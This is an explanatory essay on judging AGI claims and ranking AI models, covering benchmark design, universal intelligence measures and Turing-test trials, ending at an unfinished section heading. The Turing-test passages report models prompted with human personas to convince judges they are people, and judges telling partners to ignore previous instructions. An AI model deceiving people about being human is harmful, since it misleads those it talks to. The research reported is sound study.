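# How to tell whether artificial general intelligence has been reached, and which of two AI models is more intelligent

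## What would have to be shown

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. On 3 September 2026 Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, told reporters that he personally believed his company had reached it, but he named no test for checking this. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that he left users to decide whether the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, qualifies. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a press account in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing".

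Mark Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper, for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can stand in for human intelligence in almost any operation. In 2001 Shane Legg, unaware of that paper, coined the term again for a book by Ben Goertzel, which put more weight on self-understanding and on learning to solve problems that were unknown when the system was created. Legg, now at Google DeepMind, co-wrote *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which recounts this history and adds that people often use the term as shorthand for various kinds of highly capable AI.

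Arguments about machine intelligence mix two claims that need different evidence. A threshold claim is that a system has reached a stated level, such as AGI. A ranking claim is that one model is more intelligent than another, whatever level either has reached. Astra could be the most intelligent model in existence and still fall short of AGI. Showing that two models both count as AGI would not show which is more intelligent.

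### What a threshold claim has to fix

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". To test whether a system meets this definition, somebody would first have to specify the range of tasks, the human comparison group, the level of performance, the test conditions and the reliability required. The charter's wording helps with perhaps two of these five.

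Anyone claiming that a machine can do "most" work first has to specify the range of work. "Most" could mean most occupations, most of the tasks within them, or most of the wages paid, and it may or may not include plumbing. Early definitions covered physical jobs such as making coffee or fixing a car. When robotics lagged, most of the field narrowed the range to what a person can do at a computer, and later to the economically valuable part of that, as Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* recounts. Each change made the definition easier to meet, even without any improvement in the machines.

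Even when researchers agree on a list of tasks, they disagree about how to use it to measure a system's generality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria for AI systems that act on their own, describes two approaches. Some researchers look at the minimum performance a system maintains across tasks, and others at the number and diversity of tasks it has mastered. One severe weakness greatly lowers a system's rating under the first approach but has very little effect under the second.

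A comparison with humans also has to specify which humans. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, use a well-educated adult and explicitly exclude the pooled knowledge of all such adults. Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, compare systems with skilled adults. One of the rival definitions collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) requires an AI to beat the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. The choice matters because a score on contract law that beats most adults may be a poor one among lawyers.

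The level is a position within the chosen group. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarizes the levels that Morris and colleagues set above the lowest as the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles, followed by better than all humans. A level that sounds modest can be hard to reach when it applies to many abilities at once. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties, and one profile they consider is a system above the human median on all ten. If the ten were unrelated in people, only one person in 1,024 would meet that standard. Human abilities do correlate, so the true share is larger, but fewer than half of the sample would pass unless the correlation were perfect.

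Burnell and colleagues want people and machines to be tested under the same conditions, including the same instructions, time and tools. In their example, if a system may search the internet during a test of its memory for historical events, the test measures how well it searches. Letting people use the same search engine makes the comparison fair again, but it no longer compares memory.

The last item, reliability, is easy to overlook because an average score hides it. Burnell and colleagues note that the same AI system can give very different results when it repeats a task. Suppose two systems each score 90% on a hundred tasks. One always fails the same ten, so its owner can avoid using it for those and rely on it for the rest. The other fails each task at random on one attempt in ten. If a job requires ten such tasks in a row to succeed, the erratic system finishes it about 35% of the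 time (0.9¹⁰). Whether it "outperforms humans" depends on how often people fail at the same job and how much harm a failure does.

*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes an index that scores a system separately on each family of abilities. The score for a family is the system's worst result on any set of tests in that family, under fixed resources. The system reaches a level only if every family's score clears that level's threshold, so a claim that it has reached the level can be checked as a series of yes-or-no questions.

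### When an order exists

A ranking claim requires no human data. It requires only an order, and the order may not exist. Take three invented models with scores out of 100 in three subjects:

| Model | Coding | Law | Biology | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 70 | 80.0 |
| B | 85 | 75 | 60 | 73.3 |
| C | 95 | 60 | 80 | 78.3 |

A beats B in every subject. This is a case of dominance, which means that one model does at least as well as another on every task and better on at least one. A's weighted total exceeds B's by 5 times the weight on coding, plus 5 times the weight on law, plus 10 times the weight on biology. That sum is positive for any positive weights, so A ranks higher no matter how much law matters compared with biology.

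Neither A nor C dominates the other. A's lead over C is 20 times the weight on law, minus 5 times the weight on coding, minus 10 times the weight on biology, which can be positive or negative. With equal weights, A is ahead by 80 to 78.3. With half the weight on coding, a tenth on law and four tenths on biology, C is ahead by 85.5 to 81. If coding and biology count equally, A leads whenever law carries more than 3/11 of the total weight, about 27%. Further testing of the two models will not reveal the right weights, because they depend on what someone wants the models for.

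Choosing which subjects to test is already a choice of weights. Without law in the table, C dominates A. If the table had a fourth subject in which B beat A, A would no longer dominate B. Dominance therefore depends on the list of tasks, and it can only become rarer as the list grows. A plain average also gives every point the same value, although going from 90 to 95 in coding may be much harder than going from 60 to 80 in law.

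The same three models show that a model can pass a threshold for general intelligence and still rank below one that fails it. If the threshold is 65 in every subject, A passes and C fails, even under weights that rank C above A.

The company Artificial Analysis combines many test results into one index. When Astra launched, it scored 61 on this index, level with its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 66, according to Goldstuck's *AI is now superior to humans*. On AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can carry out a workflow of several steps, Astra scored 41.4% and Sol scored 18.1%. Someone who wants to automate office work has good reason to rank Astra above Sol, even though the two tied on the index.

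If two models can be ranked by intelligence, showing which ranks higher takes weaker evidence than showing that artificial general intelligence has been reached. David Rein, a computer scientist at the testing organisation METR, told Science News that people can learn little about real-world capabilities from the results companies publish, but that these results can be reasonable for comparing models. That seems right, as long as the models were tested in the same way.

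### What exactly took the test

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The model is the trained network itself, and most current tests run it inside a harness, the software that handles its memory, its tools and repeated calls to it. The score measures the whole system, which consists of the model, the harness and their settings. Business Standard reported that the same model, Astra, scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark under the standard harness and 99.9% under another that let it keep its own reasoning from one move to the next.

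Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, because companies often do not disclose how the parts work and people will use the whole system anyway. They concede that the intelligence attributed to a model then depends on the harness around it, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. This is tolerable for a claim that a system has reached a threshold, as long as the claimant names the system, but it is a bigger problem for a claim that one model is more intelligent than another. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, points out that OpenAI tested Astra with the company's own harness, while the models in the comparison could run under different configurations. Using the same harness for every model removes that difference, but the harness may suit one model better than another.

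A benchmark can also become saturated, meaning that the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. Two models at 99% may be near equals, or one may be far stronger on harder tasks that the benchmark lacks. A top score does not show that a model has reached AGI, because the test is only as hard as its designers made it. ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI-3, has said that saturating its benchmark would not prove AGI, according to Goldstuck.

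### Why a score is not yet intelligence

Even if the harness is fair and the scale leaves room for higher scores, the result measures performance on certain tasks, while the claim is about intelligence. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers intend it to measure, and a test can have it for people but lack it for machines. A person who passes the bar exam can usually write a legal brief without inventing facts. That inference is less reliable for AI models. Science News reported that, as of 2025, models still routinely fabricated information in legal briefs, and passing such an exam was little guarantee of expert performance in practice.

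One threat to validity is contamination, the presence of test tasks or close copies in a model's training data. A contaminated model may be recalling an answer it seems to work out. The usual remedy is to keep the tasks private, and Burnell and colleagues also ask for an independent party to audit the tasks and results. Access to the tasks matters too. OpenAI's o3 model solved more than a quarter of the very hard problems in a benchmark called FrontierMath, but Science News noted that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to its problems, which may explain part of the success.

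Even if a test's tasks are kept private, a developer who knows what kind of problem the test uses can produce thousands of similar ones and train a model on them, which can lead to a high score. The model really does get better at such problems. François Chollet, who created the first ARC-AGI benchmark, argued in 2019 that benchmark performance therefore measures skill, and that enough training data can produce skill without any general capacity to reason. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises the argument. If two people reach the same standard at chess, one after a month and the other after ten years, they are equally skilled, but most people would expect the fast learner to do better at an unfamiliar game.

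If the list of tasks is fixed, an employer might reasonably answer that a system which fills in tax returns correctly is worth having however it learned to do so. That answer is weaker when the list can change, because nobody has training data for a task that nobody foresaw, and the system has to be able to learn it. Some researchers go further and treat learning from little data as part of intelligence itself. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that a truly intelligent system would learn and reason better than a person despite having read far less. Burnell and colleagues judge a system by what it can accomplish, whatever the mechanism, but they also include learning among their ten faculties.

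### Four definitions and their evidence

ARC Prize bases its definition of AGI on Chollet's distinction between having a skill and being able to acquire one. The table lists this definition alongside those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, and Hendrycks and colleagues.

| Definition | What AGI means | What the decisive evidence would be |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than humans | Results in paid work of many kinds, with little human direction |
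| Google DeepMind's levels (Morris and colleagues) | Breadth and depth of performance, in graded levels | Scores on a wide range of tasks, set against those of skilled adults |
| ARC Prize | The ability to learn any skill as efficiently as a person | The amount of experience a system needs on unfamiliar tasks, compared with people |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | The cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult | Tests of human cognitive abilities, with no major area missing |

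These definitions cannot be ranked from lenient to strict. A heavily trained system that does most paid work better than people do, but forgets whatever it learns as soon as a session ends, could satisfy OpenAI's charter. It would fail the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, who count the long-term storage of new information among their ten core abilities. A system with all the abilities of a well-educated adult but no specialist knowledge would meet their definition, which is meant to describe "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". It could well fail the charter's test, because tax lawyers and engineers would outperform it at their own work.

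AGI can also be defined so that the level of ability hardly matters. Musser observes that level and generality are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. In a 2023 essay, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. By that definition, AGI arrived at least three years before Astra.

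## Formal measures of intelligence over all possible tasks

Any list of tasks leaves some out, and the omissions can decide which of two models ranks higher. One way to avoid this is to include every possible task. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected informal definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into the ability to "achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then wrote a formula for this ability that covers every environment a computer program can describe.

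### A score over every computable environment

The formula describes an agent and an environment that take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one example, the environment tosses two coins each round, and the agent earns a dollar if it correctly guesses how many land heads. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one every time. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices after some rounds and changes its guess. Almost any game, problem or test fits this scheme, because whoever designs the environment decides what earns a reward.

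An agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), added up over every environment μ in the set E.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent: a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, based on everything that has happened so far |
| μ | One environment: a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward |
| E | All environments that a program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1 |
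| V(μ, π) | The total reward the agent can expect in that environment |
| K(μ) | The length in bits of the shortest program for the environment, in effect its best possible compression (its Kolmogorov complexity) |
| 2^(−K(μ)) | The weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit of program |
| Υ(π) | The agent's score |

The weights must be unequal because there are infinitely many environments, and giving each the same positive weight would make the sum infinite. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6, 8 for the first four values of k, but its fifth value is 58. The first four numbers are consistent with 58, yet it would be the wrong answer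 on an IQ test. When simple environments have more weight, an agent that prefers simple explanations does better on average.

The weight depends on how complex an environment is, not how hard it is. An environment can have elaborate rules and still be trivially easy, because it gives the full reward whatever the agent does.

The formula ranks simple agents in a believable order. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a very low score because chess is one environment with a small weight and Deep Blue could do nothing else. A crude agent that only records which action has brought the most reward after each observation scores higher, and one that also remembers the previous step scores higher still. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, scores highest. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far and picks the action with the highest expected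 reward. Nobody can build it because no computer can carry out the calculation. Rewards that an agent earns while still learning count towards its score, which helps fast learners, but unlike Chollet's definition, the formula does not equate intelligence with learning efficiency.

Legg and Hutter's measure, Υ, gives every agent a single number, so it can rank any two agents by intelligence even when each is better than the other at some tasks. It is much less useful for telling whether AGI has been reached, because no value of Υ marks that point. Legg and Hutter did not know where people would fall on the scale. They even wondered whether a human, whose brain is specialised for the human senses, would score much higher than some learning algorithms.

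*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), which proposes other ways of comparing agents, objects to the preference for simplicity because environments with a complexity of 100 or less almost completely determine the score, although almost all environments are more complex. An environment with a 100-bit program has a weight of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. A hundred bits is about twelve characters of ordinary text, and the rules of chess or a tax code would take far more in a typical programming language. Two models could therefore have nearly the same Υ even if they differed enormously at everything people would pay for.

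### How one bit can reverse the order

The length of a program depends on the language. In the theory, the language is a reference machine, which is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Suppose only two environments matter. In one language, the shortest program for the first environment takes one bit and the shortest for the second takes two, which gives weights of 0.5 and 0.25. Another language swaps the two lengths, and therefore the weights.

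| | Reward in environment 1 | Reward in environment 2 | Score with weights 0.5 and 0.25 | Score with weights 0.25 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.325 |
| Agent B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.525 |

The ranking has reversed even though neither agent has changed. A leads only if the first environment's weight is more than 1.5 times the second's. Because the weights are powers of two, the first environment's program must be at least one bit shorter than the second's.

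Changing the language, or reference machine, adds at most the length of a translator program to any complexity, because the translator lets one machine run another's programs. This hardly matters for many purposes in mathematics, but a ten-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of up to 1,024, and a much smaller change can reverse the order of A and B. According to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011), a reference machine like Lisp, a programming language built around lists, gives more weight to environments that lists describe compactly. One like Prolog, which is built around logical rules, favours environments with a logical structure. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), someone who picks the machine can make any single environment determine almost all of an agent's score.

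Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, worked out how bad this can get. They used a slightly wider class of environments and let later rewards count for less. In their results, "arbitrarily close" means within any margin, however small, that one names in advance:

- Whatever machine the measure uses, there is another machine such that an AIXI built on it scores arbitrarily close to the lowest score that any agent can get.
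- For any given AIXI, there is a measure on which it scores arbitrarily close to 0 while other agents score arbitrarily close to 1.
- For any agent that a computer can run, including one that does nothing, there is a measure on which it scores arbitrarily close to the best possible.
- Over all computable environments, no agent dominates another.

A short proof shows that a given AIXI can score close to 0 under some weighting of environments. Consider an environment that gives a reward of 0 forever if the agent's first action is the one this AIXI chooses, and 1 forever after any other first action. If this environment gets 99% of the weight and the remaining 1% is spread over all the others, this AIXI scores at most 0.01, and every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99. This weighting is allowed because every computable environment still has some weight.

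The proof about dominance uses a similar method. An environment can lead two agents to the point where they first choose differently, then give a reward of 1 forever for one choice and 0 forever for the other. Putting nearly all the weight on an environment that favours the lower-ranked agent then reverses the ranking of any two agents with different scores. Leike and Hutter do not state this last step as a theorem, but it follows directly from their proof.

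These proofs show that bad machines exist, and Leike and Hutter call theirs "unnatural". They hoped that their results would guide the search for a natural one. An earlier attempt by Markus Müller ranked machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the calculation has no stable solution. Another option is to require a short translator to and from a trusted machine, but someone still has to choose that machine. Legg and Hutter had expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference for highly capable agents. That may be true of their scores, but people mostly argue about models that are close together, and a small change in how tasks are weighted can reverse the order of such models.

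### Tests built on the formula

The second obstacle is that nobody can compute K in general, even if everyone agrees on a machine. To prove that a program is the shortest for its job, one would have to try all the shorter ones. Some of them would keep running, and no general method can tell which of these will eventually finish. Legg and Hutter reply that the definition of randomness has the same problem. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, but statisticians check for many, and the definition is still useful as the ideal that their tests approximate.

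Legg and Veness avoided computing K by generating programs at random, bit by bit, and using each one as an environment. A given program of n bits turns up with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so short programs appear more often, and a plain average of the rewards approximates the weighted sum. Their reference machine was BF, a language with eight symbols. They discarded environments that computed for too long. They also ran each program twice, once with the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random averages zero.

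They tested six agents, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs. With 100,000 turns per environment, the agents ranked as they expected. The random agent scored lowest, followed by one that tracks the average payoff of each action. Three versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much reward each action will bring in each situation, scored higher. MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI, scored highest.

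MC-AIXI fell in the ranking on shorter runs, apparently because its complex model of the world is slow to learn. The choice of test length can therefore also decide whether a slow, powerful learner ranks above a quick, limited one. The results held when the researchers changed the number of symbols or the order in which the program outputs rewards and observations. But these are small variations on one machine, and the researchers acknowledge that they had tried no other. Their evidence that the test works is that it ranked the agents as they already expected, in an order few people would dispute.

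In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) gave complex environments more weight than Legg and Hutter had. They designed an "anytime" test intended for people, animals and machines, which adjusts the environments to the test-taker's level. An examiner can stop the test at any time and get an approximate score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs.

*Comparing humans and AI agents* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, 2011) reports the first trial of that design, a simplified version that ignored speed and used seven fixed exercises. The player moves among three to nine cells. One computer-controlled figure leaves rewards in the cells it visits, another leaves penalties, and both repeat a fixed pattern of moves. The player has to work out which figure leaves rewards and follow it. Twenty research students and staff from a university department averaged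 a reward of 0.237. The Q-learning algorithm averaged 0.259, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Twenty tests are too few to establish that Q-learning and the human participants were equal, and the researchers had tuned Q-learning beforehand by trying 400 settings on similar environments. Taken at face value, though, the 2011 scores meant that a simple learning algorithm had matched educated adults on a test designed to favour neither. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they concluded that the test was not general enough. Legg and Veness suspected that patterns this simple just suit algorithms. Both reactions seem reasonable, but in both cases the researchers trusted their informal judgement over the formal score.

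### Why a measure has to favour some problems

Weighting all problems equally avoids favouring any of them when every set of weights is open to dispute, and it is possible for a finite set of problems, but the resulting average is useless for comparing learners. Suppose a learner sees the first two bits of a three-bit sequence and predicts the third. Across all eight sequences, from 000 to 111, a learner that always repeats the second bit is right four times, and so is one that always predicts the opposite. Any other rule also gets four right, because each pair of opening bits is followed by a 0 in one sequence and a 1 in another.

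The no-free-lunch result in learning theory, as stated in *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026), is that all learning algorithms have the same expected error when averaged uniformly over all possible target functions. Some learners are still better than others in practice, because most problems in that average have no pattern to learn, while the world has many patterns. The no-free-lunch result implies that a measure can distinguish between learners only if it gives some problems more weight than others, as Occam's razor and all benchmarks do.

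### Whether anyone can decide that a system is AGI

Majumdar builds this dependence into a definition of AGI. A system is AGI only relative to a family of tasks, a probability distribution over them, a performance measure and a resource budget. Given these, it must meet nine conditions, including breadth, transfer from earlier tasks, robustness and well-calibrated confidence. Calling a system AGI has no definite meaning without specifying the distribution.

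Some of the theorems behind this are weaker than they sound. To prove that a system can be AGI under one distribution and not under another, Majumdar uses distributions with a single task each, one that the system does well and one that it does badly, but nobody would claim generality over a single task. Another theorem is supposed to show that "arbitrarily small" changes in the distribution can destroy AGI status. But if the claim allows failure on 5% of tasks, the proof requires moving more than 5% of the weight onto a task that the system fails. A very small change is enough only when the system is already close to the limit. With a failure rate of 4.9%, for example, a shift of about 0.1% would be enough.

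Majumdar also proves that a system's lowest possible weighted average over a finite list of tasks, across all choices of weights, equals its score on its worst task, and concludes that every threshold claim must depend on the weights. The theorem seems to allow an exception for a claim that sets a minimum for every task, such as 65 in every subject, which does not depend on weights. Such a claim still depends on which tasks are on the list, and if one of them is impossible, every system fails.

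The paper's last argument, about undecidability, uses Rice's theorem, a classic result in computer science about properties of what programs do rather than how they are written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property. Majumdar treats being AGI as a property of this kind. If that is right, any computable procedure for certifying AGI would give a wrong answer or no answer for some systems, and a system could not reliably certify itself.

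Rice's theorem matters very little to an examiner who estimates a system's pass rate from samples. The theorem also covers the question of whether a program ever prints the digit 7, and programmers routinely answer that for particular programs. The examiner has one system to assess, can put a time limit on each task, and does not need to know anything about the program inside. If she draws 1,000 tasks at random from the stated distribution and the system passes 900, the 95% confidence interval for its true pass rate is about 88% to 92%.

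Majumdar gives a bound that helps an examiner who scores a system on the same n sampled tasks it adapted to. The expected gap between that score and the system's average score on fresh tasks from the same distribution is at most √(2I/n), where I is the amount of information the system has kept about the sample. The expected gap is zero if the system has kept none, while in cases of contamination I is large.

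Sampling cannot prove that a system will never fail, and it provides no information about tasks outside the distribution. Undecidability is an obstacle for anyone who needs that proof for arbitrary systems, such as a developer whose AI is supposed to certify each of its own successors. But most definitions of AGI tolerate some failures, so an estimate is enough if someone has specified which tasks to sample and how often.

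Legg and Veness suggest that a principled approach is to build a reference machine that resembles the real world, so that each challenge is as likely in the test as in life. But a farmer and a programmer face different challenges, so somebody would have to decide whose challenges to copy, and nobody has yet found a neutral way to do that. Once that choice is made, "A is more intelligent than B" has an exact meaning, and anyone with enough computing time can estimate whether it is true.

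## Human judges in conversation: imitation tests and preference votes

A tester can let people ask a machine whatever they like and rely on their judgement, instead of drawing up a list of tasks. Alan Turing proposed the best-known test of this kind in 1950. He replaced the question "can machines think?" with the imitation game, a party game in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman and has to work out which is the woman, while the man pretends to be her. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before.

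In the standard version of the Turing test, an interrogator talks to a machine and a person and has to say which is the person. The machine passes if interrogators do no better than chance. Many people quote a lower threshold because Turing also predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) points out that this was a forecast, not the criterion. Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old boy from Odesa, convinced 33% of the judges at one competition, which is enough to meet the forecast but well short of the 50% expected by chance.

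### The trials by Jones and Bergen

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, two cognitive scientists, began with a simpler test in which each judge talked to one partner, either a person or a machine. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reported a public trial in which the best version of GPT-4 convinced judges that it was human in 49.7% of games, while real people convinced them in 66%. A year later, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reported 54% for GPT-4 and 67% for people. These percentages are hard to interpret because a judge who talks to only one partner has nobody to compare that partner with and can answer "human" every time.

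Jones and Bergen moved to the three-party version in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026) gives the full results and adds a longer trial. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 workers from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. The judge chatted with a person and an AI system on a split screen for up to five minutes, then picked the one that seemed human. A typical conversation had eight messages.

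The researchers tested GPT-4.5 and Llama-3.1-405B, each with two prompts. In the plain prompt, they told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge it was human, and they gave it useful background such as recent news. The persona prompt added an instruction to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, the researchers also tested ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, and GPT-4o with the plain prompt. The table gives the share of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human.

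| System | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-405B, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-405B, plain prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, plain prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Most judges recognised ELIZA as a machine, so they could tell some machines from people. Without that evidence, a result near 50% could mean that the judges were merely guessing.

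The 73% for GPT-4.5 is odd for a test of whether judges can tell a model from a person. Judges who reversed every verdict would have been right 73% of the time, so they noticed a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, argue that a machine should never do better than 50% and that a higher figure means the experiment was flawed. Jones and Bergen's explanation is more convincing. Judges compare each partner with their own idea of how people and machines write, and a model can fit their idea of a person better than a real person does. Some people would also seem more human than others if two people took the test against each other.

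These results are nearly useless for ranking models by intelligence. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, though hardly anyone would call the two equally intelligent. GPT-4.5 was slightly behind Llama with the plain prompt but 17 points ahead with the persona prompt. The persona prompt raised GPT-4.5's score by 37 points, more than the gap between any two models given the same prompt.

Should the model or whoever wrote the prompt get credit for the pass? Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs some instruction, and that without any, a language model would fail simply by identifying itself as an AI. A developer could also train the same behaviour into the model. This is a fair defence of the claim that the system passed, but GPT-4.5 failed to work out for itself how to act when the plain prompt told it only its goal.

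The judges rarely tested for intelligence. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They most often cited writing style to explain their verdicts. The few judges who typed nonsense or told their partner to ignore all previous instructions were right most often. A partner's ignorance was also one of the best clues that it was human, so a model that answers every question correctly is less likely to pass as human.

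### Longer games and more careful judges

Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 Prolific workers, fixing conversations at 15 minutes because five minutes is short. They replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, with GPT-5. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games and Llama in 56% when the models had the persona prompt, compared with 17% for ELIZA. Conversations had nearly three times as many messages as before, but judges still could not reliably tell the person from either model.

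Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran imitation games of 30 to 100 minutes in Finnish. They expected the machine to fail, because models are trained on much less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language. Each judge sent the same questions to a person and to ChatGPT 5.2, which had written its own role prompt from the instructions for human players. At the end, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Judges who relied on language were wrong more often than right. Many took colloquial words as a sign of a human, but the model also used them often.

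In the Finnish test, the machine passed if the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance, which is easier to achieve with a small sample. Of the 33 judges who decided, 52% were right, and the 95% confidence interval for their true accuracy runs from roughly 35% to 68%. Judges who could identify the machine two times out of three might well have produced this result. The pass that Jones and Bergen reported is more convincing because they used larger samples and included ELIZA for comparison.

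Other researchers have found that better conditions help judges. Rahimov and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, on paid workers in the United States. When workers chatted with it alone for two minutes and the model had a humanlike persona, 44% recognised it as a machine. In another version, workers talked to a person and the model side by side for five minutes, had to pass a quiz on the instructions, and earned a bonus for a correct answer. In that version, 71% were right. Because several conditions changed at once, it is unclear which of them helped, and a much stronger model might still have passed as human under all of them. Rahimov and colleagues also describe a test with no time limit in which judges identified GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, 97% of the time.

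More text does not always help judges tell humans from models. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people picked the human discussion over a model-simulated one 61% of the time, and they did not do significantly better with longer discussions.

A judge might do better at recognising a friend than at recognising a human in general. Wellyanto and colleagues built a system to imitate one of the paper's authors, using ten years of that author's private messages, and asked the author's friends and colleagues to identify the real person. The judges picked the author over the system in 13 of 20 rounds. When the system was paired with a friend who was also imitating the author, judges picked the system in 7 of 10 rounds. Neither result is distinguishable from chance with so few rounds.

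None of these researchers selected judges for their skill at spotting AI, and the evidence on whether experience helps is mixed. In the 2023 trial, judges who knew more about language models were more accurate. In the three-party trials, neither this knowledge nor frequent chatbot use consistently affected accuracy. Jones and Bergen suggest recruiting experts in AI or psychology and letting people practise with feedback.

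Better judges could succeed only if the machine's text still differs from human text. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond pass or fail* that a machine can pass either because its text is the same as human text or because the judge misses the differences. They showed more than 3,800 people pairs of written answers to questions about short stories, one by a person and one by a GPT model, and scored how well people told the two apart, with 0 meaning no better than guessing.

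| Who or what told the answers apart | Human and GPT-4 answers | Human and GPT-5 answers |
|---|---|---|
| People looking for the AI answer | 1.36 | 0.77 |
| People looking for the human answer | 1.10 | 0.27 |
| Simple statistical classifier, share correct | 98% | 93% |

People did much worse with GPT-5's answers than with GPT-4's. But a classifier that looked only at features such as length, typing errors and punctuation still got 93% right, and GPT-5 did far better than people when it acted as the judge, scoring about 2 on the same scale. So people were missing differences that were still in the text. The study used single written answers rather than live chats, where a model can adapt to the judge, but it is still a good reason to think that passing depends partly on the judges.

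### Could a lookup table pass?

The philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that a machine could pass an imitation test without any intelligence. In his example, programmers write down every sensible conversation that fits into a test of a given length. The machine takes the conversation so far, finds one on the list that begins the same way, and types the next line. Its answers would be as good as the programmers' own, but it only searches a list. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a machine produces its answers, not only on what the answers are.

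One reply is that nobody could build the table. It would need an answer for every possible sequence of messages from the judge. If the judge can choose among a million sensible messages at each turn, Jones and Bergen's five-minute chats, with about four messages from the judge, would require 10²⁴ entries. The 15-minute chats, with about eleven, would require 10⁶⁶, which is more than the number of atoms in the Earth. Llama-3.1-405B has about 4 × 10¹¹ adjustable numbers, so it cannot contain such a table and must produce its answers in a more compact way.

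Block knew that his machine was impossible in practice, but an imaginary machine was enough to make his point about what the word "intelligence" means. Someone assessing a real system knows that it is not a giant table, so their evidence for intelligence is the conversation together with the machine's limited size. That evidence gets stronger as the conversation becomes longer and less predictable. If most judges ask about the weather and the weekend, their conversations are weak evidence, because a fairly small stock of prepared answers can cover many of their questions.

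Turing had a much more demanding conversation in mind, one that could touch on almost any subject. If experts questioned a system for hours about law, mathematics and their own jobs and still could not tell it from a skilled person, that would be serious evidence of general ability. Some forecasting questions about AGI include a hard Turing test of this kind, but no trial so far has been nearly as demanding. An AGI could still fail such a test, because a system that knows far more than any person has to hide some of that knowledge to pass.

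### How votes become ratings

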